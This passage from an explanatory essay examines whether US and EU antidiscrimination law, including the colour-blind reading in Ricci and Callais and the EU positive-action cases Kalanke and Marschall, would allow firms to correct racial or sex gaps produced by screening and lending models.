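Under American law, the answer to that last question is increasingly no. The Equal Protection Clause binds public bodies, and the Supreme Court applies the same standard to private organisations that receive federal money. Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026), in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, contrast two readings of the clause. On the first, a racial rule that entrenches a hierarchy is worse than one that helps to dismantle it. On the second, the Constitution is colour-blind and both rules are equally suspect. The Court has moved to the second reading. It ended race-conscious university admissions in 2023.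 In *Louisiana v. Callais* (April 2026), it rejected the creation of a second majority-black electoral district and focused the law on present-day intentional discrimination. Five weeks later, a majority referred approvingly to "our colorblind Constitution" for the first time.

A group-specific cut-off is plainly vulnerable on this reading, but Banks and colleagues think the legal risk extends much further. They rely on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam after white candidates outscored black ones, and the Court held that this discriminated against those who had done well. By the same reasoning, if an employer finds that a screening model selects white applicants far more often, and retrains or replaces it to narrow the gap, a court could call that racial discrimination too.

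A colour-blind rule could leave a racial gap in place and forbid attempts to reduce it. A model can produce such a gap, or rely on proxies for race, without any person considering race, but anyone who notices the gap and tries to reduce it does consider race. Even the bank's option of raising the cut-off to 35% for everyone might be open to challenge if the bank chose that figure to help group A.

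Banks and colleagues predict that the Court's reasoning may lead here, and they oppose that outcome. The reasoning can be read more narrowly. New Haven discarded the exam after people had spent months preparing for it, whereas an employer can compare models before anyone applies. Pauline Kim, a legal scholar whom Banks and colleagues cite, argues that race-aware correction of a model does not classify anyone by race. Her argument fits Karvonen and Marks's method well, because engineers need examples labelled by race to find the pattern inside the model but then apply the same adjustment to every candidate.

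Colour-blindness is easier to defend as a rule for officials than as a theory of what makes discrimination wrong. If institutions usually misuse racial preferences, a flat ban might do less harm than case-by-case judgement, even though some preferences are harmless or good. This argument depends on evidence about how institutions behave, and it is a weak reason to stop an employer from checking its software for bias.

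EU law also protects both sexes and all ethnic groups, but it makes an exception for positive action. Most of the case law concerns jobs for women. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a German rule that gave women automatic preference over equally qualified men where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule that let the employer choose the man for reasons specific to him. A later directive requires large listed companies to give at least 40% of non-executive directorships to the under-represented sex by 30 June 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *Affirmative action*. The directive doesn't specify which sex, so it would help men where women dominate a board.

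The exception has limits. *Positive action for women in European Union pension systems* (2026) notes that the Court has long prohibited special pension advantages for women, even though they usually have a compensatory aim, and recently confirmed this in *Melbán* and *Sergamo*. If judges applied the employment cases to lending, the bank's separate cut-offs would probably fail. They do more than break ties, because an applicant from A with a risk of 34% gets a loan while one from B with a risk of 26% does not. Software also applies them automatically, without checking whether anything about Owen should change the decision.
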